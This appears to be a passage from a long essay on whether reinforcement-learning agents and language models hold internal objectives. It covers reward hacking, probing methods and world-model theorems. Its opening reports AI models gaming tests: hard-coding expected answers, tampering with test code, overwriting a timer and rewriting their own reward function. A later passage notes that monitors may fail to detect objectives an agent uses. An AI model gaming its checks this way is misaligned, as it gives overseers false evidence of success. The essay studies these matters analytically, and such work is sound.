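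Language models later began to exploit their tests, for instance by hard-coding the expected answers. Turner argues in *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target* that this does not refute his view, though many people thought it did. Hard-coding an answer is specification gaming, meaning that the model finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well, and it does not show that the model cares about the score itself. Turner still holds that reward is not by definition an agent's goal and that realistic reward functions do not represent goals. The essay's third main claim predicts that systems trained by reinforcement learning won't primarily optimise the reward signal, and he considers this supported so far. He cites an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic gradually nudged its Claude models towards rewriting their own reward function, which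 they did in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

That experiment tests only a narrow part of the prediction. A model could choose its actions to get reward without ever touching the code that computes it, and Turner accepts that there is no reliable way to test for this. He has also withdrawn one of his original arguments, that reward-seeking would have to develop early in training, when the agent doesn't yet know what reward is. Language models have already read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so the training can reinforce any thoughts they have about it. For this and other reasons, Turner now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that standard training won't produce it spontaneously.

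Some readers of the later post doubt that the distinction matters much. One argues that models such as OpenAI's o3 want to "solve the task" in a sense closer to the reward than to what people intended, since it can include tampering with test code. Another cites a model that was supposed to speed up a function and instead overwrote the timer. Whether this counts as gaming the specification or seizing the reward depends on whether the timer is an input to the reward function or a part of it.

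### Learners inside the policy

Even model-free training, such as REINFORCE, can produce a policy that pursues reward. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. A simple network without inputs learns to pull left. If the reward moves to the right lever, the network keeps pulling left until further training slowly changes its behavior. Now suppose the network has a memory and receives its past rewards as inputs, and the reward switches sides from time to time during training. Once trained, this network can switch levers after a few failures without any further change to its weights. Its policy can track which lever is likely to give a reward and choose accordingly, even though REINFORCE has no model of the levers.

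This example shows that a policy trained with a model-free method doesn't necessarily ignore reward. But it doesn't show that the policy contains an internal objective, because a rule such as "after five failures in a row, switch" would produce much the same behavior and take far less time to compute. The example also requires the policy to observe its rewards. The box-filling robot can't read its scale, so it could learn something similar only from visible signs of success.

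### Scoring imagined futures

An agent that plans also needs some way to score futures that haven't happened. In chess, the rules determine who has won, so a programmer can write the test into the planner. For most goals in the outside world, no such test is available.

Suppose the goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. A score computed from the agent's current observations falls whenever the agent looks away from its paperclips, and it stops working if someone replaces the camera. A score computed from the agent's internal picture of the world avoids these problems, but to write it in advance, the designer would have to know how the agent will represent paperclips after years of learning. The practical alternative is to learn a function *u*(*x*) from examples of states and their scores. This argument shows that writing the score in advance is difficult, but nobody has turned it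 into a proof that doing so is impossible. The argument applies to the robot, whose scale can weigh the box in front of it but not an imagined one, so the robot has to predict what the scale would read in order to compare plans.

A planner with a learned reward model has an internal objective, but only an approximate one, and searching harder makes the errors worse. If 1,000 plans are equally good and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed, the model will overrate the plan that looks best by about 3.2 standard deviations on average, and with a million plans by about 4.9. In practice the errors are not independent, and a planner may find whole families of plans that the model overrates, such as holding a photograph of a full box in front of the camera. Beyond a certain point, then, extra computing time may bring the agent no closer to the training objective. An agent can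 counter this by staying near plans that it has already tried, but it then relies more on habit.

### Language models as tables of shallow circuits

*LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits*, posted on LessWrong in March 2026, applies similar ideas to language models. In 2019, its author would have expected systems as capable as those of early 2026 to be relentless optimizers, but did not see this in the early 2026 models. To explain this, the author proposes that a language model holds an enormous collection of small circuits of limited depth, which can work on one another's output. The model selects circuits that suit the text so far and uses them to produce the next token (a word or part of a word). "Lookup table" is a loose description, because the entries are computations rather than stored answers.

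Such a collection could be very large because of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) constructs a one-layer network with about *m*^(2/3) neurons that approximately computes, for every pair among *m* features, whether both are present. For 1,000 features, that means 499,500 pairs and about 100 neurons, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Deeper networks of width *d* can similarly emulate circuits of width about *d*^1.5, which is roughly 1.4 million for GPT-3's width of 12,288. Depth doesn't grow in this way. The post estimates that each matrix multiplication in GPT-3 takes 13 or 14 successive steps, and the number of layers limits how many multiplications can follow one another.

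If the computation that selects the circuits is shallow too, the model can't deliberate for long about what to try. The post finds this in models that try one strategy after another and learn little from the details of each failure, and in reward hacking that looks opportunistic and unplanned. These are one observer's impressions of early 2026 models. A reader of the post suggests that training might have this result because gradient descent adjusts each weight to do better on individual examples, which may favour many specialised fixes. Evolution, by contrast, tests a mutation over a whole lifetime, so a general learning mechanism helps every time the animal uses it.

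*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) claims that a language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. This claim is only about behaviour. If it is true, the rarity of a task should predict a model's failures better than it predicts a person's, which could be tested using chess with slightly altered rules. But a planner with a poor world model in unfamiliar situations would also fail on rare tasks, so this pattern could not show that a model lacks an internal objective.

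Most objections to the shallow-circuits argument dispute the inference that a whole made of shallow parts lacks agency. A single logic gate is as shallow as a circuit can be, but enough of them together can carry out any program. People rely mostly on simple habits and still pursue long-term goals. The post treats the single token passed from one run of the network to the next as a bottleneck, because it carries perhaps ten bits. One reader points out that later runs can also draw on internal states from earlier ones, which hold much more information. The author concedes that written chains of reasoning allow far more serial computation and has not worked out how they affect the argument.

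The post also speculates that a model with a trillion parameters contains fewer than a quadrillion circuits, few enough for safety training to check nearly all of them. Another reader asks what it would mean for a circuit that does addition to be aligned. This is a fair question, because an objective need not be in any single circuit. A model that writes down a goal, compares several plans in its own text and follows the best one is ranking outcomes and acting on the ranking, even if no single run of the network does so.

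## The view that an objective is represented only relative to a reader

The arguments from size and from running time both assume that an agent either has an internal objective or lacks one, regardless of who examines it. Another view is that whether an agent has an objective depends partly on the reader, meaning whoever or whatever extracts information from the agent. Readers with different limits, or different assumptions about how the agent plans, can attribute different objectives to the same agent, or find none.

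### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) asks whether an observer could infer what people want from what they do, given that people often act against their own interests. It describes a person by a reward *R* and a planner *p*. The reward assigns a number to each action in each state. The planner turns any reward into a policy, and it contains all the person's rationality and bias. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with an observed policy π if *p*(*R*) = π.

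Every reward is compatible with every policy π, because some planner outputs π whatever reward it receives. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, since the argument holds even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every state.

The natural response is to choose the simplest compatible pair, but three degenerate pairs stand in the way:

- (*p*_π, 0): an indifferent planner, which outputs π whatever the reward, with a reward of 0 everywhere.
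- (*p*_g, *R*_π): a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for the action π would take and 0 for any other.
- (−*p*_g, −*R*_π): a contrary planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for the action π would take and 0 for any other.

A box-filling robot drops blocks until the box holds ten, then waits. A sensible description is that it plans ahead and wants a full box. The degenerate descriptions are that it wants nothing and follows a rule, that it enjoys each step of the rule for its own sake, and that it hates each step and always does what it hates most.

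Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program. A little extra code that applies *p* to *R* turns any program for a compatible pair into a program for π, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π. A program for any of the three degenerate pairs needs only a few more lines than a program for π, so all three are close to the minimum, at least in a reasonable programming language. The sensible pair also has a counterpart of almost the same length, (−*p*, −*R*), in which the person wants the opposite and plans against getting it. An observer who accepted this counterpart and tried to help would work against everything the person wanted.

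Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify which behaviour counts as bias, and by how much. For example, irrelevant digits can change what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. But behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program for it might work by running a sensible planner on a sensible reward. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the sensible pair, because their programs would contain it. If the compression argument is right, this is true of some trained agents. But the difference in length might be only a few bits, and a change of programming language could reverse it.

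A limit on running time doesn't remove the degenerate pairs either. The indifferent planner is as fast as π. The greedy planner looks slower, since it has to run π once for each action it scores, but a planner that reads the reward's source code can find π there and run it just once. Limiting only the planner or only the reward also fails, because the greedy pair has a very simple planner and the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward.

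### Restricting the planner

A better way to exclude degenerate pairs is to restrict the class of planners, for instance to those that maximise total expected reward. This excludes the indifferent and contrary planners, along with the perverse twin of the sensible pair. *R*_π remains compatible with the observed policy, since a maximiser that earns a point for each step of π will follow π. The zero reward also remains compatible, because it makes every policy optimal. Some early methods of inverse reinforcement learning avoided the zero reward by looking for the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. To exclude *R*_π, the observer must restrict the rewards too, for instance to those that depend only on the number of blocks in the box. Even then, the robot might want exactly ten blocks, or it might value each additional block up to the tenth.

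Observed behaviour cannot justify these restrictions, because every excluded pair predicts it perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions when the agent is a person, and suggest that humans must share some, since they often agree about what others want. Perfect rationality is a poor assumption for a limited agent. An observer who assumed that the robot with three-step foresight planned perfectly would conclude from its random early moves that it didn't care about full boxes. An observer who knew how far ahead it looked could explain why it wandered at first and moved purposefully at the end. Researchers can learn how far ahead an agent looks from its code if it is like the simulated bird of Sorg and colleagues. Nobody wrote the planner in a trained network, so they have to look for one inside.

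Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that goal-directedness has no objective measure, only a degree of fit between a formal model and a system. A mouse that runs towards cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and in a maze without cheese, wandering at random is as good a way of seeking cheese as any other. These examples show that an observer needs a list of candidate goals and an account of how the agent plans to answer a question about its goals. But once the observer has fixed both, there is a fact about how well each candidate predicts the agent's behaviour.

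Looking inside the agent helps only if the observer can interpret what is there. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. If she wants his money, her program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. If she wants to flatter him by letting him win, her program estimates the chance from his confident manner and calls if it is below one half. An observer could tell from the code which goal Alice has if the variable named "chance of winning" really does stand for that, but the activations of a neural network have no names.

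### Information that a reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define how much a limited reader can learn from a signal. Let *X* be an internal state, *Y* the fact of interest, and *V* the class of readers allowed. A reader *f* sees *x* and assigns a probability *f*[*x*](*y*) to each possible *y*. It can also predict with no input, written *f*[∅]. The definition compares the best predictions with and without the state:

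*H*_V(*Y* | *X*) = inf over *f* in *V* of E[−log₂ *f*[*x*](*y*)]

*H*_V(*Y* | ∅) = inf over *f* in *V* of E[−log₂ *f*[∅](*y*)]

*I*_V(*X* → *Y*) = *H*_V(*Y* | ∅) − *H*_V(*Y* | *X*)

Here "inf" means the lowest value that readers in the class can reach or approach. The last line gives the usable information in bits, which is never negative because readers in the class must be allowed to ignore *X*. If *V* contains every possible function, the usable information equals Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another.

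Encryption separates the two measures completely. Suppose the scale under the robot's box broadcasts each reward in encrypted form, and the robot stores the broadcast in memory. The reward is 0 or 1 equally often, so a reader with no input faces one bit of uncertainty. Before each run the scale draws a new pair of keys, publishes the encryption key and keeps the decryption key secret. It adds random padding to the reward before encrypting it. Each encrypted message corresponds to only one reward, so Shannon's measure gives

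*I*(*X*; *Y*) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit,

which is all there is to know. An unlimited reader can extract this bit by trying every key. If the encryption is secure, an efficient reader without the secret key can do no better than a coin toss, to within a negligible margin, so

*I*_V(*X* → *Y*) ≈ 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

Without padding, a reader could encrypt 0 and 1 with the public key and see which result matched. If the key were permanent instead of new, the class of efficient readers would include a program with the secret key written into it. That program would count even if nobody could find it, because the definition depends only on the best reader in the class.

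Decrypting the message raises its usable information from almost nothing to one bit. This can't happen under Shannon's measure, since processing a signal can never increase its mutual information with anything else. Xu and colleagues consider this an advantage of their definition, because it explains how a network's layers can make a fact easier to read without receiving new data about it.

### Weak probes, strong probes and control tasks

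A probe is a reader with limits that the researcher chooses, so its successes and failures depend partly on that choice. A weak probe can miss a representation. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a highly nonlinear encoding may contain a lot of information, little of which a given reader can use. Suppose two units in the robot's network are each on half the time, independently, and the box is full exactly when one is on and the other off. Together they carry one full bit about the box. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, recovers none of it, but a probe with one small hidden layer can recover all of it.

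A strong probe has the opposite problem, because it may compute something the agent never did. If an early layer of the robot's network copies the camera image, a strong enough probe can learn to count the blocks in that copy. The probe's accuracy would show that the image contains the answer, but not that the robot counted the blocks.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and used the same label wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. They defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

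| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe did almost as well on arbitrary labels as on grammar, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo represents. Shrinking its hidden layer made it much more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. On a harder task, finding which word each word depends on, a probe with two hidden layers still beat the simplest probe after tuning, by 92.8% to 91.0%, which suggests that the simplest probe couldn't extract some of the information about syntax.

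Selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second, by 31.4 to 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which helps a probe to memorise. Control accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that prompts the model reached 74% accuracy on random labels. By Hewitt and Liang's measure it would be the least selective probe tested, though the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

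A control task has to match the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on states from a model's written reasoning to predict whether copying a state into another run will recover the answer. Copying early states succeeds more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore gives every state at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position.

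Testing a probe on random labels doesn't detect every form of outside help. A probe might have enough capacity for a short counting routine but not for memorising a thousand labels. It would then be highly selective even though it did the counting itself. Running the same probe on the raw camera images would reveal this. If it does equally well there, the network's processing didn't help this probe.

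### The form and the content of a goal

Even with a perfect probe, a researcher has to specify what to look for. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) borrow the linguistic distinction between syntax, the form of an expression, and semantics, its meaning. They treat reward in reinforcement learning as form, consisting of numbers and rules for adding them up over time and averaging them over possible outcomes. The meaning is a preference over policies. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, just as a word has no meaning outside a language.

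Two different forms can have the same content. Let Φ(*s*) be the number of blocks in the box in state *s*, and replace the robot's reward *R* with

*R*′ = *R* + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where *s*′ is the next state. Over a long run the added terms cancel, except for −Φ at the starting state, which is the same for every policy. *R* and *R*′ therefore rank all policies identically. The subtraction is essential, because a robot that gained points for adding blocks but lost none for removing them could add and remove the same block for ever.

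The two rewards are equivalent for a planner with unlimited foresight, but the choice between them affects how a limited agent behaves. Like the earlier substitute of one point per block, *R*′ can guide a robot that looks only one step ahead, while *R* gives it no guidance until the box holds nine blocks. A researcher who decoded the numbers would still need to know how the robot plans before predicting what it would do.

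Some objectives can't be expressed in a given form. Abel and Ho cite a theorem that in any finite environment of the standard kind, there is some division of policies into acceptable and unacceptable that no Markov reward (one that ignores earlier history) can express. Suppose a robot alternates between two rooms and must use the same arm in both, left or right. Under a Markov reward, a policy's value is the sum of one term for the arm it uses in the first room and one for the arm it uses in the second. The two acceptable policies therefore have the same combined value as the two unacceptable ones, so they can't both be worth more than the unacceptable ones. An agent with this objective would have to store it in another form, perhaps as a logical rule or a small program, and a probe trained to find Markov rewards would miss it.

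Abel and Ho also describe a test that depends less on a goal's form. Goals, unlike habits, combine with new knowledge. If experimenters move the water in a maze and a rat soon stops going to the old place, psychologists take this as evidence of a goal. The same test would work on a robot, whatever form its goal took.

### The agent as its own reader

A good reply to the claim that representation is relative to a reader is that every agent already contains a reader, and this reader is the one that matters for what the agent does. If a state sits at layer 20 of an agent's 24-layer network, the last four layers have to turn it into an action, so a researcher can choose a probe with about the same capacity as those layers. The agent can't use a fact at that point if the four layers couldn't extract it, even if a stronger probe finds it. But if the layers contain the key to an encrypted reward,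 the agent can use the reward even though an outside probe detects only noise.

This reply removes much of the arbitrariness, but matching capacity shows only what layers of that size could extract. The actual layers, with their particular weights, may not use the fact at all, so the researcher still has to intervene. Intervening also provides evidence that behaviour alone cannot. If changing a stored target sends the robot towards the new target in unfamiliar situations, that rules out the indifferent planner, whose policy would stay the same whatever the reward. The sign of the stored numbers is still a convention, because a planner that seeks high numbers and one that seeks low numbers can pursue the same outcome.

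Some information also has uses other than ranking outcomes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports that probes on a language model agent recovered the location of its goal, but an agent's world model can include a location whether or not the agent wants to go there.

For someone monitoring the agent, the relevant reader is the monitor. If the last four layers could read an objective but the monitor couldn't, the objective would still guide the robot's actions, and the monitor's failure to find it would not be evidence that it was absent.

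## Whether theorems about capable agents reach the objective or stop at the world model

Probes and interventions examine one agent at a time, but a theorem could show that every agent that performs well enough must contain a certain structure. Several such theorems exist, and most concern a world model, a structure that predicts how the world responds to actions. Each also requires a standard of good performance, and therefore an objective. The theorist may fix the objective, give it to the agent as an input or vary it from test to test, and this choice largely determines whether the theorem can establish anything about an internal objective.

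### From regulators to memory

The oldest result is the Good Regulator Theorem, which Conant and Ashby published in 1970 under the title *Every Good Regulator Of A System Must Be A Model Of That System*. A system is in state *S*, a regulator takes action *R*, and together these determine an outcome *Z*. A good regulator makes the entropy of *Z* as low as possible. A regulator isn't optimal if, in a given state, it randomises between actions with different outcomes, because it could lower the entropy by always taking the action whose outcome is more common overall. An optimal regulator may therefore randomise only between actions that lead to the same outcome. Conant and Ashby treat this remaining randomness as needless complexity. Without it, the regulator takes one fixed action in each state, which is what they mean by a model of the system.

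John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) objects that this is a very thin notion of a model. A regulator that copies its input to its output counts as a model. So does one that takes the same action in every state, as *General agents contain world models* points out. The regulator also has nothing to reconstruct, because the proof assumes that it observes *S* directly.

The objective in this theorem is always low entropy in the outcome, which is hardly a goal. A robot that always leaves its box empty achieves zero entropy, and so does one that always fills it. A reader of *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025), which extends the result to regulators with imperfect knowledge, similarly objects that low entropy means only that outcomes fall in a narrow range, wherever that range lies.

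Wentworth repairs the theorem in two steps. He first replaces low entropy with high expected utility and gives the regulator an observation *X* that may leave *S* uncertain. Two observations that imply the same probabilities for *S* pose the same decision problem, so a regulator that doesn't vary its responses needlessly will respond to both in the same way. It therefore behaves like one that calculates the distribution *P*(*S* | *X*), discards *X* and acts on the distribution. But the equivalence is only in behaviour, so a table that maps each *X* to an action would satisfy it.

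Wentworth's second step adds a memory. The regulator observes *X* and stores a summary *M*. It then receives further data *Y*, which determine the decision problem it faces, and acts on *M* and *Y* alone. Wentworth assumes that the regulator acts optimally and that *M* carries as little information as optimal action allows. He also assumes that whenever two observations imply different probabilities for *S*, some *Y* makes the best action differ between them. *M* must then distinguish any two such observations, or the regulator would act suboptimally on some problem. It can't distinguish observations that imply the same probabilities, because that would take more information than optimal action requires. So *M* must encode exactly the distribution *P*(*S* | *X*).

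Suppose the box-filling robot looks into its box once, then its camera fails and a voice announces a task. If the task is always to press a green button when the box is full and a red one when it isn't, the robot needs only one bit of memory. If the voice may instead ask whether the box holds at least *k* blocks, for any *k* from one to ten, the robot must remember the exact count. It has to store more about the world because it could be given a wider range of tasks.

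The robot receives its objective with *Y*, after it has written its memory *M*, so *M* contains nothing about the objective. One reader of the post took it to show that, under plausible conditions, neural networks trained on complex tasks will use internal models "for something which resembles expected utility maximization". However, the theorem assumes the maximisation in order to derive the model. It also assumes more about memory than a capacity limit, since an agent whose memory is limited but larger than it needs could keep a copy of *X*.

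### Agents that accept many goals

*General agents contain world models* reaches a similar conclusion with no limit on memory. Its environment has finitely many fully visible states, each reachable from every other, and its transition probabilities never change. The goal that the agent receives as an input consists of sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state eventually or on the next step, and its depth *n* is the number of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order. Suppose that for every goal of depth up to *n*, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Its policy then determines an estimate of each transition probability *P*, with an error of at most

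√[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

The proof extracts the estimate by making the agent choose between two goals it can't both achieve. In Nayebi's version, the robot must drop 100 blocks, and its first action commits it to landing either at most *k* of them in the box or more than *k*. If each drop succeeds with probability 0.8, a competent robot will choose "more than *k*" while *k* is below 80 and "at most *k*" once *k* reaches 80. An observer who offers this choice for every *k* can estimate the probability from the value at which the robot switches. With δ = 0.1, the error bound on this estimate is about 0.19 at depth 11 and 0.06 at depth 101.

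The theorem depends on long-term goals. The paper also proves that an agent can be optimal for every goal it must achieve on the next step while its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities. The extraction method can work even when the theorem's premise fails. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, yet the average error of the extracted model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*.

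The word "contain" in the title means that a world model can be extracted from the agent's choices. The extraction uses nothing else, so it would work just as well on an enormous lookup table with a row for every history and goal. The paper notes that it proves that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

The prover supplies the objective, varies it and has to know what each version means. The paper compares its result with two older problems. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model. The theorem addresses the remaining case, deriving a world model from a policy and a goal. Because it takes the goal as given, it can't prove that the agent has one.

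Nayebi relaxes the assumptions considerably. His agents may randomise, may not observe the full state, and need only have low regret on average. In each test, an agent bets on whether a given sequence of actions will produce a given result. If the result has probability *p*, let *m* be the distance between *p* and ½. An agent that makes the worse bet with probability *w* then has a regret, as a fraction of the best possible score, of

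δ = *w* · 4*m*/(1 + 2*m*).

When *p* is 0.8, a regret of 0.05 therefore means the agent makes the wrong bet only about 7% of the time. But even perfect betting shows only whether *p* is above or below ½. To recover the value of *p*, Nayebi has the agent choose between the bet and lotteries with various known chances of winning.

His result on memory concerns pairs of histories that end in the same observation. Suppose that some result has a probability of at least ½ + γ after one history and at most ½ − γ after the other. An agent whose memory is in the same state after both will bet the same way each time, and one of the bets will be bad. If its memory merges the histories in a fraction *q* of the tests, its average regret is at least

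*q* · 2γ/(1 + 2γ).

With γ = 0.3 and *q* = 0.2, that is 0.075, so an agent with less regret must distinguish more of the histories. This holds for agents of any size and applies to their internal states as well as their choices. But Nayebi adds that no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish internal states that its goals never test. If the objective is the same in every test, the tests don't require a memory state that represents it.

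### Agents trained on one reward

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider an agent with a single fixed reward in an environment with *n* fully visible states and *m* actions. An observer initially treats all possible transition probabilities as equally likely, then learns which memoryless, deterministic policy is optimal for that reward. As long as the reward is not the same in every state, learning the policy gives the observer exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits of information about the environment.

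The proof relies on symmetry. Swapping the effects of two actions in some state produces an equally likely environment with a different optimal policy. All *m*ⁿ policies are therefore equally likely to be optimal, and since ties have probability zero, learning the optimal one narrows down the environment by a factor of *m*ⁿ. If the robot's state is the number of blocks in the box, from 0 to 10, and it can drop a block or wait, its optimal policy gives 11 bits of information about an environment that takes 220 numbers to describe in full.

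These 11 bits are exactly enough to store a table that lists one of two actions for each of 11 states, so such a table contains all the information that the theorem requires. The theorem requires the same amount for every reward. An observer who saw the policy but knew nothing about the environment would learn nothing about the reward, because for any reward, every policy is equally likely to be optimal. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about how an agent stores its information, and their result does not yet cover agents that have memory or fall short of the optimum.

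Some agents store more than a policy. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, study agents that have learned an action-value function *q*. Its values must satisfy

*q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · [*r*(*s*′) + γ*V*(*s*′)],

where the sum runs over possible next states *s*′. Training normally adjusts *q* to fit the environment's probabilities *P*. Letcher and colleagues hold *q* fixed, take the reward as known and solve for *P*, which gives the world model implicit in the agent's values.

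Suppose the robot's box holds nine blocks and γ = 0.9. A successful drop fills the box and is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A miss leaves nine blocks in the box, which is worth 8.78 according to the robot's stored values. If its value for dropping a block is 9.76, the chance *p* of success must satisfy 10*p* + 8.78(1 − *p*) = 9.76, so *p* is about 0.8. If a drop could also break the block, there would be two unknown probabilities and only one equation, so a second equation would have to come from the robot's values for another objective. For finite environments without randomness, the theorem needs only one reward function, and almost any reward function works. For finite environments in which any state may follow any other at random, it needs as many reward functions as there are states.

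The experiments suggest that fewer objectives can be enough in practice. An agent controlling a two-jointed arm learned to reach four fingertip positions. Its action values were rather inaccurate, but the model extracted from them was good enough to train new policies for goals the agent had never pursued, including reaching a target velocity. These policies performed almost optimally. In a task where a car has to climb a hill, Letcher and colleagues trained one agent on target positions and another on target velocities. The squared difference between the two extracted models was about 42 times smaller than that between either model and the true dynamics. Agents with different objectives can thus have almost the same world model, so finding the model reveals little about the objective.

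*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) provides similar evidence from a game. It tested a value function trained only on reward by slightly altering observed states and recording how the predicted value changed. The results showed that the function reflected facts such as when the player can collect a diamond and how food and water affect health.

An agent that uses a value function to rank and choose actions comes close to having an internal objective. But these agents have value functions because their designers built them in. The theorem describes what such a function implies about the world and doesn't show that a capable agent must have one.

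### Regulation as compression

Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, does derive an objective of a kind. He treats the world *W* and the regulator *R* as two programs that interact and produce a record *x*, such as the temperature of a room over a day. *K*(*x*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x*. A good regulator makes the record simpler, so he compares *K* with the regulator switched off and switched on and calls the reduction Δ. He also defines *M*(*W*:*R*) as the number of bits saved by describing the world and the regulator together instead of separately. If programs of length *L* have a prior weight of 2^(−*L*), any pair of programs that explains the observations has a probability of at most

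*C* · 2^(*M*(*W*:*R*) − Δ),

where *C* is a constant. If switching the regulator on makes the record 100 bits simpler, a pair that shares only 80 bits has a probability of at most about *C* in a million. In this sense a successful regulator very probably carries information about its world. The argument depends on description length, and its preference for short programs is an assumption about the prior.

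Ruffini also shows that the regulator behaves as if it were minimising *K*(*x*). He describes this as a representation statement, not a mechanism. The regulator need not calculate *K*, and no program can in general. The objective also depends on which record the theorist chooses to measure. Thermostats that hold a room at 20 degrees and at 35 degrees may produce equally simple records, so they can have the same "as if" objective despite their different targets.

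Ruffini compares his result with the Internal Model Principle, a theorem of control theory that is sharpest for linear systems. Under this principle, a controller that follows a whole class of signals perfectly must contain a copy of the process that generates them. These signals include the target that the output should follow, so the principle comes closer than the other results to showing that a controller must contain something about its target. For a thermostat with a constant setting, the copy is an integrator, a component that adds up past errors. But the same integrator works for every constant setting, and the setting arrives from outside as part of the error signal. The controller therefore has to contain a model of how its target changes over time, but not the particular target.

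### What changes when the objective varies

These theorems show that when some quantity changes, a competent agent must respond to the change. A fixed quantity gives the agent no change to respond to, so what the theorems can establish about an objective depends on whether the objective varies and how the agent learns of it.

The theorems constrain an agent least when it has one fixed objective in one environment. Harwood and colleagues show that its policy must reflect the environment, but a table of actions can do that. Any argument that this agent has an internal objective must rest on something besides performance, such as a limit on description length.

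If the agent instead receives its objective as an input, some information about that objective must reach its actions. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) defines how much. Let *Z* be a compressed code that the agent computes from its state *S* and goal *G*, and let *A* be the best action. The code is action-sufficient if *I*(*A*; *G* | *S*, *Z*) = 0, meaning that the goal adds no information about the best action once the state and code are known. If this quantity is above zero, no amount of data or training can remove the resulting error. A code is value-sufficient if it preserves everything the goal implies about expected return.

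Information about a goal can be enough to determine its value but not enough to choose an action. Suppose an agent on a line of integers can move one step left or right and has to reach another point. The distance to the goal determines the value, but it is the same for a goal one step to the left and a goal one step to the right, so an agent that kept only the distance couldn't choose the right direction. Hyeon and colleagues found a similar problem in the cube tasks of OGBench, a benchmark for goal-reaching agents. Policies that used codes learned from value estimation had much lower success rates than policies that learned codes for choosing actions, even though both received perfect intermediate goals and the value estimates correctly rose along the way.

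Action sufficiency is still a weak requirement. A code containing only the instruction "move left" satisfies it without ranking any outcomes. The agent needs more if it receives its goal once and has to remember it. Suppose someone tells the robot at the start to put *k* blocks in the box. Any two values of *k* call for different actions once the box holds the smaller number, so the robot's memory has to distinguish all of them. The robot also has to use that memory, and altering the stored number would change its target. Performing well therefore requires the robot to represent its current target. However, the training objective as a whole is to carry out whatever instruction the robot receives. This never changes, so the robot doesn't need to represent it separately.

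In other cases the agent has to infer its objective from clues. Nayebi proves a corollary for evaluations with hidden regimes, which covers pairs of histories that end in the same observation but belong to different regimes. If the best bets on the same test are clearly opposite, an agent with low regret must have different memory states after the two histories, at least in most such cases. The objective could be part of what differs between regimes. Suppose a robot is putting blocks in a box for a customer who wants either five or ten. A lamp shows which at the start, and a green light comes on when the customer is satisfied. When the box holds four blocks, the robot must remember what the lamp showed to bet well on whether one more will turn on the green light.

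The corollary concerns predictions about observations, so it wouldn't apply if the customer's wishes affected only a scale that the robot can't read. The same reasoning should extend to rewards, because a robot that couldn't tell the two customers apart would have to disappoint one of them, but Nayebi does not prove this. Even where the corollary applies, it requires only a record of which regime the agent is in, and one bit that selects between two stored routines would be enough.

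In the remaining case, the objective stays fixed while the environment changes. *General agents contain world models* reports a 2024 result by Richens and Everitt that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of such changes must have learned a causal model of the world. Adapting to new goals requires less. If a switch and a lamp always change at the same instant, an agent can plan for any goal without knowing which controls the other, but it will need that knowledge once someone disconnects them. Observing an agent behave optimally in many environments also gives much better evidence about its reward than observing it in only one. But being able to infer the reward from behavior shows that the agent represents it only in the weakest sense, which a lookup table can also satisfy.

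### Counting policies and components

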